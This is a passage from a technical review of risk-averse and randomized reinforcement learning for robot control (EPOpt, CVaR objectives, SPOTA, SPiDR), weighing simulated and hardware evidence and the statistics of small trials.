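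It is harder to explain why the 10th percentile was 113 lower at ε = 0.4 and 158 lower at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1. Rajeswaran and colleagues do not state how many times they trained the policy at each level, and if each result comes from one run, these differences may be due to chance. When You and colleagues trained EPOpt on a different version of the hopper, its mean return had a standard deviation of 675 across six runs. The gain of 1,494 at ε = 0.1 is large enough to take more seriously, but it also needs to be checked with repeated runs.

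The test grid also gives extreme robots more weight than the training distribution, which represents the designer's belief about the robot, and this probably favors the cautious policies. In training, the torso mass followed a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. About 28 percent of those draws are more than 1.5 from the mean, compared with half of the points on an evenly spaced grid over the same range.

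In a simpler experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied only the torso mass. They trained three policies at fixed masses of 3, 6 and 9, and with each one the hopper fell when the mass differed even slightly from the training value. A policy trained at ε = 0.1 on randomly drawn masses lost almost no performance at any mass in the range. But the experiment did not include a policy trained at ε = 1, so the gain could come entirely from randomization. For the half-cheetah, they report that the ε = 0.1 policy was robust across the ensemble, but they show this only in a heat map, without a table of scores by ε.

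### Results from other groups

You et al. used EPOpt as a baseline on six simulated tasks. They trained each method six times, with 50,000 episodes per run for each baseline. They varied two parameters per task, usually density and friction, and tested every policy on 100 parameter draws. Each cell below gives the average return, followed by the average over the worst tenth.

| Task | Uniform randomization | EPOpt | Gaussian randomization | MRPO |
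|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 16.5 / −0.8 | 17.8 / −0.1 | 19.3 / −1.9 | 17.6 / −3.7 |
| Hopper | 1,768 / 442 | 1,455 / 664 | 1,993 / 593 | 1,940 / 678 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,428 / 1,895 | 2,555 / 2,132 | 2,420 / 1,957 | 2,652 / 2,523 |
| Humanoid | 71 / 8 | 82 / 10 | 72 / 9 | 100 / 35 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,272 / 2,163 | 2,328 / 2,192 | 2,475 / 2,133 | 2,295 / 2,187 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,159 / 461 | 1,160 / 360 | 1,145 / 380 | 1,268 / 515 |

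The first two columns give the cleanest comparison, because both methods drew their training models from the same uniform distribution. EPOpt scored higher on the worst tenth in five of the six tasks and lower on the walker. Jiang and colleagues' version of EPOpt did less well in their tests, scoring below plain randomization on the worst tenth in three of six tasks. But none of the six differences between these columns is larger than about 1.4 standard errors. On the hopper, EPOpt scored 222 higher on the worst tenth but 313 lower on average. Given the variation between runs, a gain of 222 would reach two standard errors only with about 22 runs per method.

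MRPO, which also trains on good models that resemble the worst one, beat EPOpt on the worst tenth in four of the six tasks. You et al.'s own method, which weights models by rank, beat EPOpt in all six. But it had an advantage because it trained on the same Gaussian distribution that the tests used, while EPOpt trained on a uniform one. Only about 13 percent of robots have a density in the outer half of the range under the Gaussian distribution, compared with 50 percent under the uniform one. Much of EPOpt's training was therefore probably on robots that the tests rarely included.

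Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 meters. This avoids a problem with returns, which can change with the robot's weight even if it walks equally well. They trained policies on six tasks and repeated the whole experiment five times, with 1,000 test episodes for each policy. The table gives average success rates for policies trained and tested on the same range of models.

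| Training algorithm | Without EPOpt | With EPOpt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 71% | 85% |
| PPO, network with memory | 41% | 15% |
| A2C (another policy-gradient method) | 77% | 8% |
| A2C, network with memory | 72% | 21% |

EPOpt helped only with PPO and a network without memory, and only in the three tasks with continuous commands: the hopper, the half-cheetah and a pendulum. These tasks are the closest to robot control. Among them, the hopper's success rate nearly doubled from 40 percent. In the other three tasks, PPO did better without EPOpt. With PPO and the same network, EPOpt also raised the score for unfamiliar models from 48 to 59 percent, but that score combines three tests, and in two of them the policy had trained on a single fixed model.

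The tail objective may not be responsible for all of these differences. Packer and colleagues trained for 15,000 episodes, at 100 per update. They kept ε = 1 for the first 100 updates and used ε = 0.1, with ten episodes per update, only for the last 50. For two thirds of training, then, EPOpt differed from plain PPO and A2C mainly in how much data it collected before each update, an amount the team had tuned for the plain algorithms. This difference in data is a more likely cause of the failures with A2C than the tail objective, and it may also explain some of the gain with PPO. Even when all training and testing used one fixed model, PPO succeeded 85 percent of the time with EPOpt and 78 percent without it, although this gap could be due to chance, since the standard deviation was 8 points.

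Two studies used a simulated robot arm that must balance a ball on a plate. In one of them, *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede trained five policies at ε = 1 and five with EPOpt's original schedule, which switches to ε = 0.1 after 100 updates. After the switch, the average return fell and the CVaR did not improve. Treede suspected that the random starting positions were the cause, since the worst episodes might have the most awkward starts instead of the worst physics. But the CVaR still fell during training when the start was fixed. This result is evidence against EPOpt more than against CVaR as a goal, because the algorithm failed to raise the CVaR it is meant to optimize.

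Muratore, Treede and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, also got unsatisfactory results with EPOpt's published settings. They raised ε to 0.2 and extended the warm start to 300 of 600 updates. The resulting policy did better than the others in a few conditions, such as very low rolling friction, but the methods that optimize the average did better in most of the remaining conditions. Treede similarly found that EPOpt's cautious policies worked well with a slippery ball but had trouble moving one with high rolling friction. He suggests setting the average friction in training above the measured value to compensate.

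### Why simulated scores are too high

The simulation optimization bias usually makes a policy's score on its training models too high. In 2019, Muratore and colleagues used this bias to decide when a policy has trained on enough models.

Their measure is the *optimality gap*, the difference in average return between the best possible policy and the policy at hand:

G(θ) = max over θ′ of J(θ′) − J(θ).

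Here J is the average return over the whole parameter distribution, which nobody can compute exactly. Replacing it with the average over n fresh models, Ĵₙ, gives an estimate:

Ĝₙ(θ) = max over θ′ of Ĵₙ(θ′) − Ĵₙ(θ).

The second term is correct on average, and the first is too high by exactly the simulation optimization bias. The estimated gap is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true one, which makes it a safe basis for deciding when to stop. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

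1. Train a candidate policy on a set of sampled models.
2. Draw fresh models and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times.
3. In each reference policy's own models, run the reference and the candidate with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
4. Average these differences and compute a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the average, by resampling the differences 1,000 times.
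5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat with more models.

The threshold was 50 and the final bound 46.4 for a ball-balancing plate, and 60 and 55.1 for a pole on a cart. The team later ran both policies on hardware. The method takes a lot of computation because each round requires 21 training runs and, with the initial settings, only a fifth of the simulated data goes to training the candidate.

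The guarantee also requires the best possible policy for each set of fresh models, but reinforcement learning may find only a locally good one. If the candidate and reference policies all learn the same poor behavior, the estimated gap will be small. SPOTA replaces a negative difference with a positive one from another reference policy if it can, and otherwise with zero, but this does not reveal a better policy that every run missed. The bound also assumes that the real robot comes from the parameter distribution. It limits only the average loss over all models, so a policy can pass and still fail badly on a few of them.

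A tail score has another bias, even when a finished policy is tested on fresh models. The threshold formula defines CVaR as the maximum of an average over all thresholds η. When a sample replaces the true distribution, this maximum is too high on average, for the same reason as the maximum over policies. Suppose a policy's returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, so its true CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 50. With ten test models, the estimate is the lowest return, which averages 91. The estimate averages 54 with 100 models and about 50 with 1,000.

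### How many tests a tail score needs

Random error is usually a bigger problem than this bias. In the earlier example, a policy returns 0 on 2 percent of models and 100 on the rest, so its CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 80. In a test on 100 models, each failure lowers the estimated mean by 1 point and the estimated CVaR by 10. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the error is typically 1.4 points for the mean and 14 for the CVaR. In 13 percent of such tests, the sample contains no failing models and the policy gets a perfect score. Reducing the error in the CVaR to 1.4 points takes 10,000 models.

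Published comparisons can rest on much smaller samples. You and colleagues' worst tenth contains only ten draws per trained policy.

Estimated percentiles are uncertain too. With 100 random models, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 10th percentile runs from about the 4th-lowest return to the 16th-lowest. For the hopper policy trained at ε = 0.1, the return jumps from 1,618 at the 5th percentile to 2,848 at the 10th, so an estimate of the 10th percentile from 100 models could easily fall on either side of the jump. With 1,000 models, the interval narrows to roughly the 8th to 12th percentiles.

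Checking only whether a serious failure exists takes fewer tests. For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one failing model, a tester needs about 3/q draws, where q is the share of models that fail. The exact numbers are 149 draws if 2 percent of models fail and 299 if 1 percent fail.

### Choosing ε

The choice of ε can start from the smallest group of models that the policy must handle, because CVaR protects any group with a probability of at least ε. The simulation budget limits how small ε can be. Keeping 24 episodes per update requires simulating 240 at ε = 0.1 and 2,400 at ε = 0.01.

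Within those limits, the hopper results suggest treating the training ε as a setting to tune. A designer can train at several levels, always including ε = 1 with the same simulation budget, then score every policy with the same measure. Scoring each policy at its own training level would be a mistake, because the same policy's CVaR at ε = 0.05 is never higher than its CVaR at ε = 0.1.

The final choice of ε depends on how much the designer values performance in the bad cases. If the score is a weighted average of the mean and the 10th percentile, the hopper policy trained with ε = 0.1 scores higher than the one trained with ε = 1 once the 10th percentile has a weight of more than about 0.1. If the score uses the 5th percentile instead, the weight must exceed 0.28. The ε = 0.05 policy has a lower mean and a lower 10th percentile than the ε = 0.1 policy, so it scores lower under any weighting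 of the two.

Picking the best of several tail levels creates another optimistic bias. If eight policies are equally good and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the highest score will be 1.4s too high on average. The winner therefore needs a second test on models that were not used to choose it.

### A test protocol before the hardware

The main test should use fresh draws from the parameter distribution, with several episodes per model to help separate the effect of the physics from chance. The policies trained at ε = 1 and on a single model should be tested on the same draws and starting positions, so that most of the random variation from the draws cancels out of the comparison. Each method also needs several training runs, because even thousands of test episodes on one policy can't show how another run would turn out.

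Random draws give an overall score but make it hard to see which parameter causes a failure. To find out, a tester can vary one parameter at a time, including values beyond the training range. Muratore and colleagues (2019) ran 360 episodes at each value and found that EPOpt, at ε = 0.2, had a lower return in ordinary conditions but better results in difficult ones, such as low friction.

Some failures appear only when two parameters change together. In the ball-on-plate study, Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two-parameter grids, with 180 episodes per cell. Changes in the ball's mass made little difference, but a slippery plate combined with a long delay often caused complete failure.

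The number of episodes such grids need rises quickly as more parameters are varied together. For 17 parameters with ten values each, varying one at a time takes 61,200 episodes, at 360 per value. Testing all 136 pairs takes about 2.4 million, at 180 per cell. Zeng and Dixit's parallel simulator would need about ten hours to run the pair tests with episodes of 1,000 steps. A full grid over all 17 parameters would need 10¹⁷ models, so only random draws can cover the larger combinations.

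All of these tests share the simulator's errors. A second physics engine, which computes contact and friction differently, can expose a policy that depends on the details of the first. Muratore and colleagues trained ball-balancing policies in the Vortex engine and tested them in Bullet, and vice versa. The learned policies performed worse in the unfamiliar engine, but randomization reduced the drop. EPOpt scored relatively low in this test, which used only the nominal parameter values.

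The second engine needs checking as well. Before comparing policies, Treede let the ball roll on a level plate and measured how fast it slowed down. The deceleration was steady in Vortex, but in Bullet it jumped between about 1.25 m/s² and zero, and balls with radii of 4 and 7 cm did not slow down at all. The planned radius of 10 cm was within the affected range. The cause may have been Bullet or the code connecting it to the rest of the software. Treede ran the remaining experiments only in Vortex.

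Treede also recorded the ball's final distance from the target and its final speed. These measurements showed that one policy, trained with random disturbances to the ball's motion instead of varied physics, had never balanced the ball, which was still rolling at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s when the episode ended. Judged by return alone, this policy looked the most robust, because its return was about 200 under almost every parameter value.

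## What trials on real robots have shown

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt only in simulation, so the evidence from real robots comes from other teams, most of whom used related methods. Most of their trials compare a policy trained on an ensemble of varied models with one trained on a single model. Far fewer compare policies trained on the same ensemble, one with a risk-averse objective and the other to maximize average return.

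A trial on a single robot also tests only one draw from the belief, and a tail objective mainly helps if the policy would otherwise do badly on that draw. If the belief is correct and ε = 0.2, there is an 80 percent chance that the robot lies outside a given policy's tail. A policy trained on the plain average may then do just as well or better, even if the tail objective works as intended. A team would need 14 robots drawn from the belief to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the worst fifth. A cheaper option is to alter one robot deliberately, as Xie, Da and colleagues did when they added mass to the Laikago.

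### Two early trials with ensembles

The first of these trials, reported in *Ensemble-CIO* (2015), predates EPOpt. Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov used the Darwin-OP, a 2.8 kg humanoid robot with 20 motors. They planned movements on the most accurate single model they could build, and the real robot fell. Feedback that corrected deviations from the plan helped somewhat, but the movements were still unstable.

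They then planned each movement on ten models at once. The models differed in limb mass (by 20 percent), the limbs' centers of mass, and the exact points where the body touches the ground (by about 5 mm). The team left the motor properties fixed because all the motors were identical and they had measured one carefully. The plan minimized the average cost over the ten models, plus a penalty for differences between the models' motor commands. Without that penalty, the result would have been a separate plan for each model. The robot then received the average of the ten command sequences.

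With these plans, the robot succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at walking forward, 95 percent at walking sideways and 80 percent at turning. It also got up from the floor with similar reliability, but broke before the team could measure the rate. The comparison with single-model plans supports planning over several models, but it provides no evidence on whether optimizing for the worst tail helps, because the objective was an average.

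Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation* (2018), used three Phantom robots, small arms with three motors each, as fingers to push a cylinder toward a moving target. Rajeswaran was on the team, but they too maximized an average. They trained three policies that differed only in the cylinder's simulated mass. The first used the measured mass of 0.34 kg, and the second used a deliberately wrong mass of 0.4 kg. The third drew the mass from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 kg and a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. For all three, they also shifted the arms' simulated bases at random by about half a centimeter, because the positions of the real bases were hard to measure and could change during use.

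The policy trained with the correct mass performed best, so in this case weighing the cylinder was better than randomizing its mass. The policy trained on varied masses was still robust, even though its distribution was centered on the wrong value.

The real cylinder was two standard deviations lighter than the training average, so only about 2 percent of the simulated cylinders were as light. A tail objective would have emphasized those cylinders only if the policy did worst on light ones. If heavy cylinders were harder to push, the tail objective would have shifted training further from the real mass.

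### EPOpt on two balancing machines

In 2019, Muratore and colleagues tested EPOpt itself on hardware. One machine, the ball-balancer, tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the center. The other, the cart-pole, moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They compared three training methods on each machine:

- EPOpt at ε = 0.2.
- SPOTA, which maximizes the average return and keeps adding models until its estimated optimality gap is small enough.
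- PPO on a single model with the manufacturer's parameter values.

EPOpt and SPOTA also used PPO for their policy updates, and all three methods trained with simulated sensor noise.

The two randomized methods varied 21 parameters for the ball-balancer, including the ball's mass and radius, the rolling friction, the motors' efficiency, the lowest voltage that moves each motor, and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds. For the cart-pole, they varied 13 parameters, including a delay of up to 20 milliseconds.

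Some of this variation was far larger than any real uncertainty. Gravity had a standard deviation of 20 percent, although its value in a laboratory is known precisely. In the ball's equation of motion, gravity is multiplied by the length of a lever arm (standard deviation 12 percent) and divided by the length of the plate (20 percent). Together, the three parameters varied the ball's response to a given motor angle by roughly 31 percent. Varying gravity can therefore stand in for errors elsewhere in the model, but it also adds extreme cases that could make up the worst-case tail that EPOpt trains on.

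On the real ball-balancer, each policy had 40 four-second runs, five from each of eight starting positions. On the real cart-pole, each had ten eight-second runs, which began after a separate controller had swung the pole up. The PPO policies solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in 2 of the 40 runs on the ball-balancer and none of the ten on the cart-pole. The policies from both randomized methods transferred in most cases.

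This is good evidence for randomization, although a policy that fails ten times in ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent. Muratore and colleagues suspected that PPO failed on the ball-balancer because the simulated rolling friction was wrong. They considered checking this by training several policies, each on a single model with a different friction value, but rejected the idea as redundant and potentially very slow. That test would have shown whether the policy needed randomization or only a better friction value.

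The trial provides much less evidence about the tail objective. SPOTA and EPOpt differ in what they maximize, how they choose training models and when they stop training, so even a clear difference in their results would be hard to attribute to the tail objective. The paper draws no conclusion about which did better on hardware. The trial also appears to have included only one trained policy per method on each machine.

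All three policies had a larger reality gap on the cart-pole. The team blamed effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart. The returns also varied more between runs, largely because the swing-up controller left the pole in a slightly different state each time.

### A CVaR constraint on a walking robot

Zeng and Dixit provide the cleanest hardware comparison between a cautious objective and the plain average. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands on flat ground. Their method maximizes the average return E[R] subject to

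CVaR_ε(R) ≥ β,

where β is a minimum that the algorithm adjusts during training. To enforce the constraint, it maximizes

E[R] + λ(CVaR_ε(R) − β),

where λ is a penalty weight. The algorithm raises λ while the CVaR is below β and lowers it when the CVaR is above β, within fixed limits. An episode with a return below the tail's threshold incurs a penalty of λ/ε times the shortfall. All other episodes count as they would in ordinary training, so the method still learns from successes, which EPOpt usually discards.

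The constraint's target, β, depends on the policy's own returns, so the constraint doesn't set a fixed level of safety. After each update, the new β is 70 percent of the old value plus 30 percent of the current ε-quantile. The CVaR can't exceed that quantile, so once returns settle, it normally stays below β. In the earlier example with returns from 10 to 100 and ε = 0.2, β would approach 20 while the CVaR stayed at 15.

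Zeng and Dixit chose this rule to keep the constraint active, so λ should keep rising until it reaches its upper limit. The method then in effect maximizes the mean plus a fixed multiple of the CVaR, a mixture that Lobo and colleagues call soft-robust. A limit of λ = 1, for example, would give the mean and the CVaR equal weight.

The tail is taken from pooled returns, so it includes episodes that went badly by chance as well as those with difficult physics. Training varied only two physical properties, the stiffness (gain) and damping of the joint controllers. It also added noise to four kinds of sensor reading and varied the speed commands, so much of the spread in returns probably came from noise and commands rather than from differences in gain and damping. On the real robot, the team set the gain to 25 and the damping to 0.5, almost exactly the middle of the training ranges.

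The simulation tests compared ten policies trained at each of five tail levels (ε) with ten trained by plain PPO, in eight altered environments. Smaller values of ε gave better results in four of them: those with drifting velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. At ε = 0.05, the mean and CVaR were nearly twice those of plain PPO with drifting readings and with delays. The ε = 0.25 policies did best with altered friction and outdated sensor readings, and plain PPO did best on a slope and with altered joint gains.

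The hardware trial compared policies trained at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.25 with one trained by plain PPO on the same randomized models. The robot walked on flat ground, crossed a ramp at 0.7 m/s, and walked on artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath to imitate rough grassland. On the turf, a run succeeded if the robot followed its commands for 80 seconds without falling.

| Test | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.25 | Plain PPO |
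|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat ground, reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp, success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp, reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Mock grass, success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Mock grass, reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

PPO had the same randomization, so the differences between the columns come from the objective and chance. On the ramp, plain PPO moved fast but lost its balance when a foot touched something unexpectedly. The ε = 0.05 policy took short steps and sometimes couldn't climb, while the ε = 0.25 policy trotted steadily and failed mostly by drifting off the side. On the grass, the most cautious policy stayed upright most often but earned the least reward.

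Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 15 runs per policy in each setting, but some of its percentages (55, 70, 30 and 85) don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 15. All the percentages would fit 20 runs. On grass, plain PPO is reported to have stayed upright for a mean of 64.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 36.0, which is impossible if every run ended by 80 seconds. The text also states that plain PPO had the highest reward rate on grass, but the highest rate in the results table is for ε = 0.25.

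If each policy had 20 runs per obstacle, ε = 0.25 succeeded 14 times on the ramp and plain PPO 6 times. Two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time. On the grass, the counts would be 17 and 11, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. These percentages do not account for picking the better of two tail levels in each setting, or for variation between training runs. The trial gives moderate evidence that the cautious objective helped on the ramp and weaker evidence that it helped on the grass. Neither obstacle was in the ensemble, so both results concern robustness to new surroundings more than uncertainty about the robot's own parameters.

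Zeng and Dixit cite two 2024 studies that apply tail objectives to four-legged robots more directly. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi and colleagues maximize the CVaR of the return. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider and colleagues train across a range of attitudes to risk, using CVaR and the Wang transform, among other measures.

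### Choosing the tail level on the robot

Since the best ε depends on the terrain, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies as it walks. They treat this as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which one repeatedly picks from several options with unknown average payoffs. The robot runs one policy for a short period, records the reward, and then runs whichever policy has the highest value of

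mean + √(2v ln(3/δ)/N) + 3B ln(3/δ)/N.

Here the mean and variance v come from that policy's past rewards, N is the number of times the robot has tried it, and B is the range of possible rewards. δ shrinks as the trial goes on. The last two terms are a bonus for uncertainty, so the robot retries policies it has rarely used and stops choosing those with consistently low rewards. The method doesn't need the slope or friction of the ground as inputs.

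In seven trials per setting, the robot took no more than 5,000 control steps, or about two minutes, to settle on the policy with the highest reward rate on flat ground (plain PPO) and on the ramp (ε = 0.25). On the grass, it rejected ε = 0.05, which succeeded 85 percent of the time, and split its choices almost evenly between the other two, which succeeded 55 to 60 percent of the time.

This happened because the bandit maximizes average reward, and the cautious policy's reward rate was lower. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit ignores the risk of failure and does not favor safer policies with lower reward. It can therefore undo the effect of training policies to be cautious.

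Each try lasted only ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds at the robot's 50 commands per second. A fall may take longer than that to develop, and each policy starts in whatever posture the previous one left the robot in, so the bandit could penalize the wrong policy for a stumble. Longer tries would reduce this problem but would delay identifying the best policy. The method also requires running the riskier policies on the robot, which may be unacceptable if a single fall would damage it.

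### Penalizing disagreement between models

SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, builds caution into a safety cost, such as a penalty for hitting an obstacle. Ordinary domain randomization can keep the average simulated cost within a limit d. The cost on the real robot may still exceed d, because the simulator is inaccurate and low costs in some simulated models can offset high costs in others.

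The method starts from a bound on that difference. Suppose a small change in the robot's state can change its expected future safety cost by at most L times the size of the change. If the simulated and real next states differ by a distance D on average, an error at one step adds at most L·D to the future cost, discounted by γ. Adding up the discounted errors over an endless run gives

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γ/(1 − γ) · L · (average D).

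At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error in the physics can make the bound much higher than the simulated cost.

Calculating D requires data from the robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulated models instead. At each step, it gives the same state and command to n models with different parameters, computes the variance of each coordinate of the next state, and adds up the variances. It multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds this penalty to the safety cost, so the policy learns to avoid states in which the models disagree. For example, if four models predict speeds of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 m/s, the variance is 0.02, and at λ = 10 the penalty is 0.2.

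A proof by As and colleagues shows that a policy that keeps the penalized cost within budget is safe on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the error term in the bound. That condition requires λ to be large enough and the real robot to be close enough to the simulated ones. If all the models make the same mistake, their predictions match and the penalty is zero.

SPiDR penalizes any disagreement between its models about the next state, even if every predicted outcome is harmless, whereas a tail objective such as CVaR responds only to low returns. But SPiDR doesn't need to sort episodes or use an adversary. In three simulated tasks, eight models were enough to stay within the safety budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

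The team tested SPiDR against domain randomization on a remote-controlled race car, with five runs per policy, and on the Unitree Go1, with ten. SPiDR differs from ordinary domain randomization only in its added penalty, so the comparison separates the effect of pessimism from that of randomization.

SPiDR kept the safety cost within the limit on both robots. Domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robots. On the car, SPiDR also earned a higher return, because the policy trained without the penalty often drove too fast and overshot its target. On the Go1, both methods' returns fell by similar amounts between simulation and hardware. The safety result on the Go1 was the same when PPO replaced the original learning algorithm.

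The trial is good evidence that added pessimism about safety can help beyond domain randomization, but it does not show whether disagreement between models is the right thing to penalize. Ordinary domain randomization with a stricter budget would also produce a more cautious policy. Comparing SPiDR with that baseline would show whether its penalty makes the policy cautious in more useful places.

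As and colleagues also tested RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method that applies a risk measure at each step, on the Go1. With RAMU, the robot followed its commands in only 12 percent of runs, with a standard error of 4.8 points, and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every run without falling. This is the only real-robot result here for a per-step risk measure, but the team used RAMU's default settings, and its random changes to the next state may have been the wrong size for the Go1. In simulation, RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on standard walking and balancing tasks and much worse on the race car. The Go1 result is therefore stronger evidence against using RAMU without tuning than against its risk measure.

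### Using the tail to choose training conditions

A study from ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, uses CVaR to select training conditions without changing the training objective. The study, *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026), defines a safety cost that rises when the robot tilts too far, folds its legs too close to its body, or hits something with its thigh or shank. During training, a separate network predicts 32 quantiles of the future safety cost from each state. The state's risk score is the average of the two highest quantiles, which represent roughly the worst 6 percent of predicted outcomes.

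The algorithm averages these scores over each episode, then runs more episodes on the types of terrain that scored high. It also replays random events from high-risk episodes, such as particular pushes or friction values. The reward and the PPO update stay the same. CeSoR, described earlier, also draws hard conditions more often, but it reweights the episodes to correct for this. The ANYbotics method doesn't, so it maximizes an average return over a harder distribution.

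In one hardware trial, an ANYmal-D robot had to cross a step 25 cm high and 40 cm deep at a commanded speed of 0.7 m/s. The team compared three ways of allocating training: the usual progression to harder terrain, a method that favors conditions in which the policy's return is changing fastest (*learning progress*), and their own method. They trained three policies with each method and ran each policy 100 times, for 300 runs per method. People then labeled the contacts from recordings.

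| Training allocation | Crossings with a shank collision, per 100 | Foot scuffs, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual terrain progression | 25.7 ± 9.1 | 31.0 ± 24.6 |
| Learning progress | 29.0 ± 5.3 | 14.3 ± 1.5 |
| Predicted safety risk | 10.7 ± 4.9 | 29.0 ± 9.6 |

The new method had 63 percent fewer shank collisions than learning progress, and the fewest of any method in all three sets of training runs. But it had twice as many foot scuffs as learning progress. Foot contacts were not part of the safety cost, so the network was not trained to treat them as risky. Ovinnikov and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on which failures the designer includes in that cost.

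A second trial used the company's production stair-climbing system, with 50 trips up and down a staircase for each policy. The robot hit a shank on 33 trips with the standard policy and on none with the new one, though the new policy's true collision rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The standard policy completed 49 trips and the new one all 50, at almost the same speed, so completion rates alone would not have shown most of the difference.

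These trials, the largest described here, support training more on risky conditions. They do not isolate the effect of focusing on the worst predicted outcomes, because no robot ran a policy whose training conditions were chosen by the *average* predicted safety cost. The team made that comparison only in simulation, with six training runs for each version. The next table gives the average success rate on rough terrain for each fraction of the worst predicted outcomes used in the score.

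| Fraction of outcomes in the score | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% ± 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 93.1% ± 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 91.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.20 | 91.3% ± 1.3 |
| All (the average) | 90.4% ± 2.5 |

Success falls steadily as the tail fraction rises above 0.05. At 0.05 it is 2.7 points higher than with the plain average, and the tail version did better in five of the six pairs of runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 5.8 points. Ovinnikov and colleagues say that the variation between runs prevents a strong conclusion about the tail. The average version improved to 91.2 percent when they removed thigh and shank contacts from its safety cost, so part of its disadvantage may come from how they defined that cost.

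### How strong the hardware evidence is

Small trials are especially a problem for methods meant to prevent rare failures. A team needs about 33 runs per policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 55 to 85 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent with the same reliability takes about 350 runs per policy. The Go2 and Go1 trials had fewer than 33 runs per policy, and only the ANYmal-D trial comes close to 350.

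Even these figures do not account for differences between training runs. To address this, the ANYmal-D trial ran three separately trained policies for each method. The 75 Go1 videos released by As and colleagues cover three methods, with five runs per policy, which implies five trained policies per method.

In a November 2026 survey, He and Xu assessed the quality of such comparisons across robot learning. They graded one main claim from each of 185 papers about applying what a robot has learned in one setting to another. A claim received one of the top two grades if the paper compared conditions that differed only in what was transferred, under the same test and budget. For the top grade, the paper also had to report the number of runs and a measure of their spread.

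Of the 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality, 34 met the standard for a controlled comparison, but only 3 of those also reported the spread. Across all 185 claims, 145 met the standard and 15 also reported the spread. He and Xu gave EPOpt the second-highest grade because its comparisons were controlled, but noted that its targets were all simulated. The grades measure how well a comparison isolates the cause of its result, not how realistic it is, so a controlled trial on a real robot that doesn't report the spread can be more useful for deployment than a simulation study with the top grade.

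The survey found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims in the literature it had collected up to July 2026. It counted a replication only if a group sharing no authors with the original work reran the same comparison under closely similar conditions, so a test on a new robot or task did not qualify. Muratore and colleagues' use of EPOpt on the ball-balancer would therefore be an extension of the original work, not a replication. One person did most of the survey's grading, and its selection of papers was not meant to be complete or representative.

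Other laboratories could replicate the main comparisons on commercial robots. The ball-balancer and cart-pole are standard teaching machines from Quanser, and the Go2 is also a commercial product. A laboratory could train several policies with Zeng and Dixit's objective and several with plain PPO, then run them all on a ramp of the same slope.

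## Updating the distribution with data from the robot

Each run on a real robot also provides data about the robot's physics. A designer can use the recordings to narrow the parameter distribution before training again, which leaves fewer bad models that the policy must handle under a tail objective. In the original EPOpt method, Rajeswaran and colleagues train a policy on the current distribution, run it for one episode on the target robot, update the distribution with the recording, and repeat.

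### EPOpt's Bayesian update

For a candidate parameter vector p, the simulator gives the probability that the recorded command moves the robot from its recorded state at one step to its recorded state at the next. Multiplying these probabilities over the episode gives the likelihood L(p). By Bayes' rule, the new belief is proportional to L(p) times the old belief P(p).

EPOpt approximates the new belief with a finite number of candidates. It draws them from a sampling distribution S, which may differ from P, and gives each one a weight

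w(p) ∝ L(p) · P(p)/S(p).

The ratio P/S, called an *importance weight*, corrects for candidates that S draws more or less often than P would. EPOpt then fits a normal distribution to the weighted candidates and trains the next policy on models drawn from it.

Suppose a cart weighs 3, 6 or 9 kg. A force of 18 N would accelerate it at 6, 3 or 2 m/s², and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The first reading is 3 m/s². Up to a constant, the likelihood of each mass is exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the reading and the predicted acceleration. The likelihoods are therefore 0.011, 1 and 0.607. If the three masses were equally likely beforehand and S draws them equally often, their new probabilities are 0.007, 0.618 and 0.375. The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 7.1 kg and a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, compared with 6 and 2.4 kg before the reading. This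 one reading almost rules out 3 kg but leaves both 6 and 9 kg plausible.

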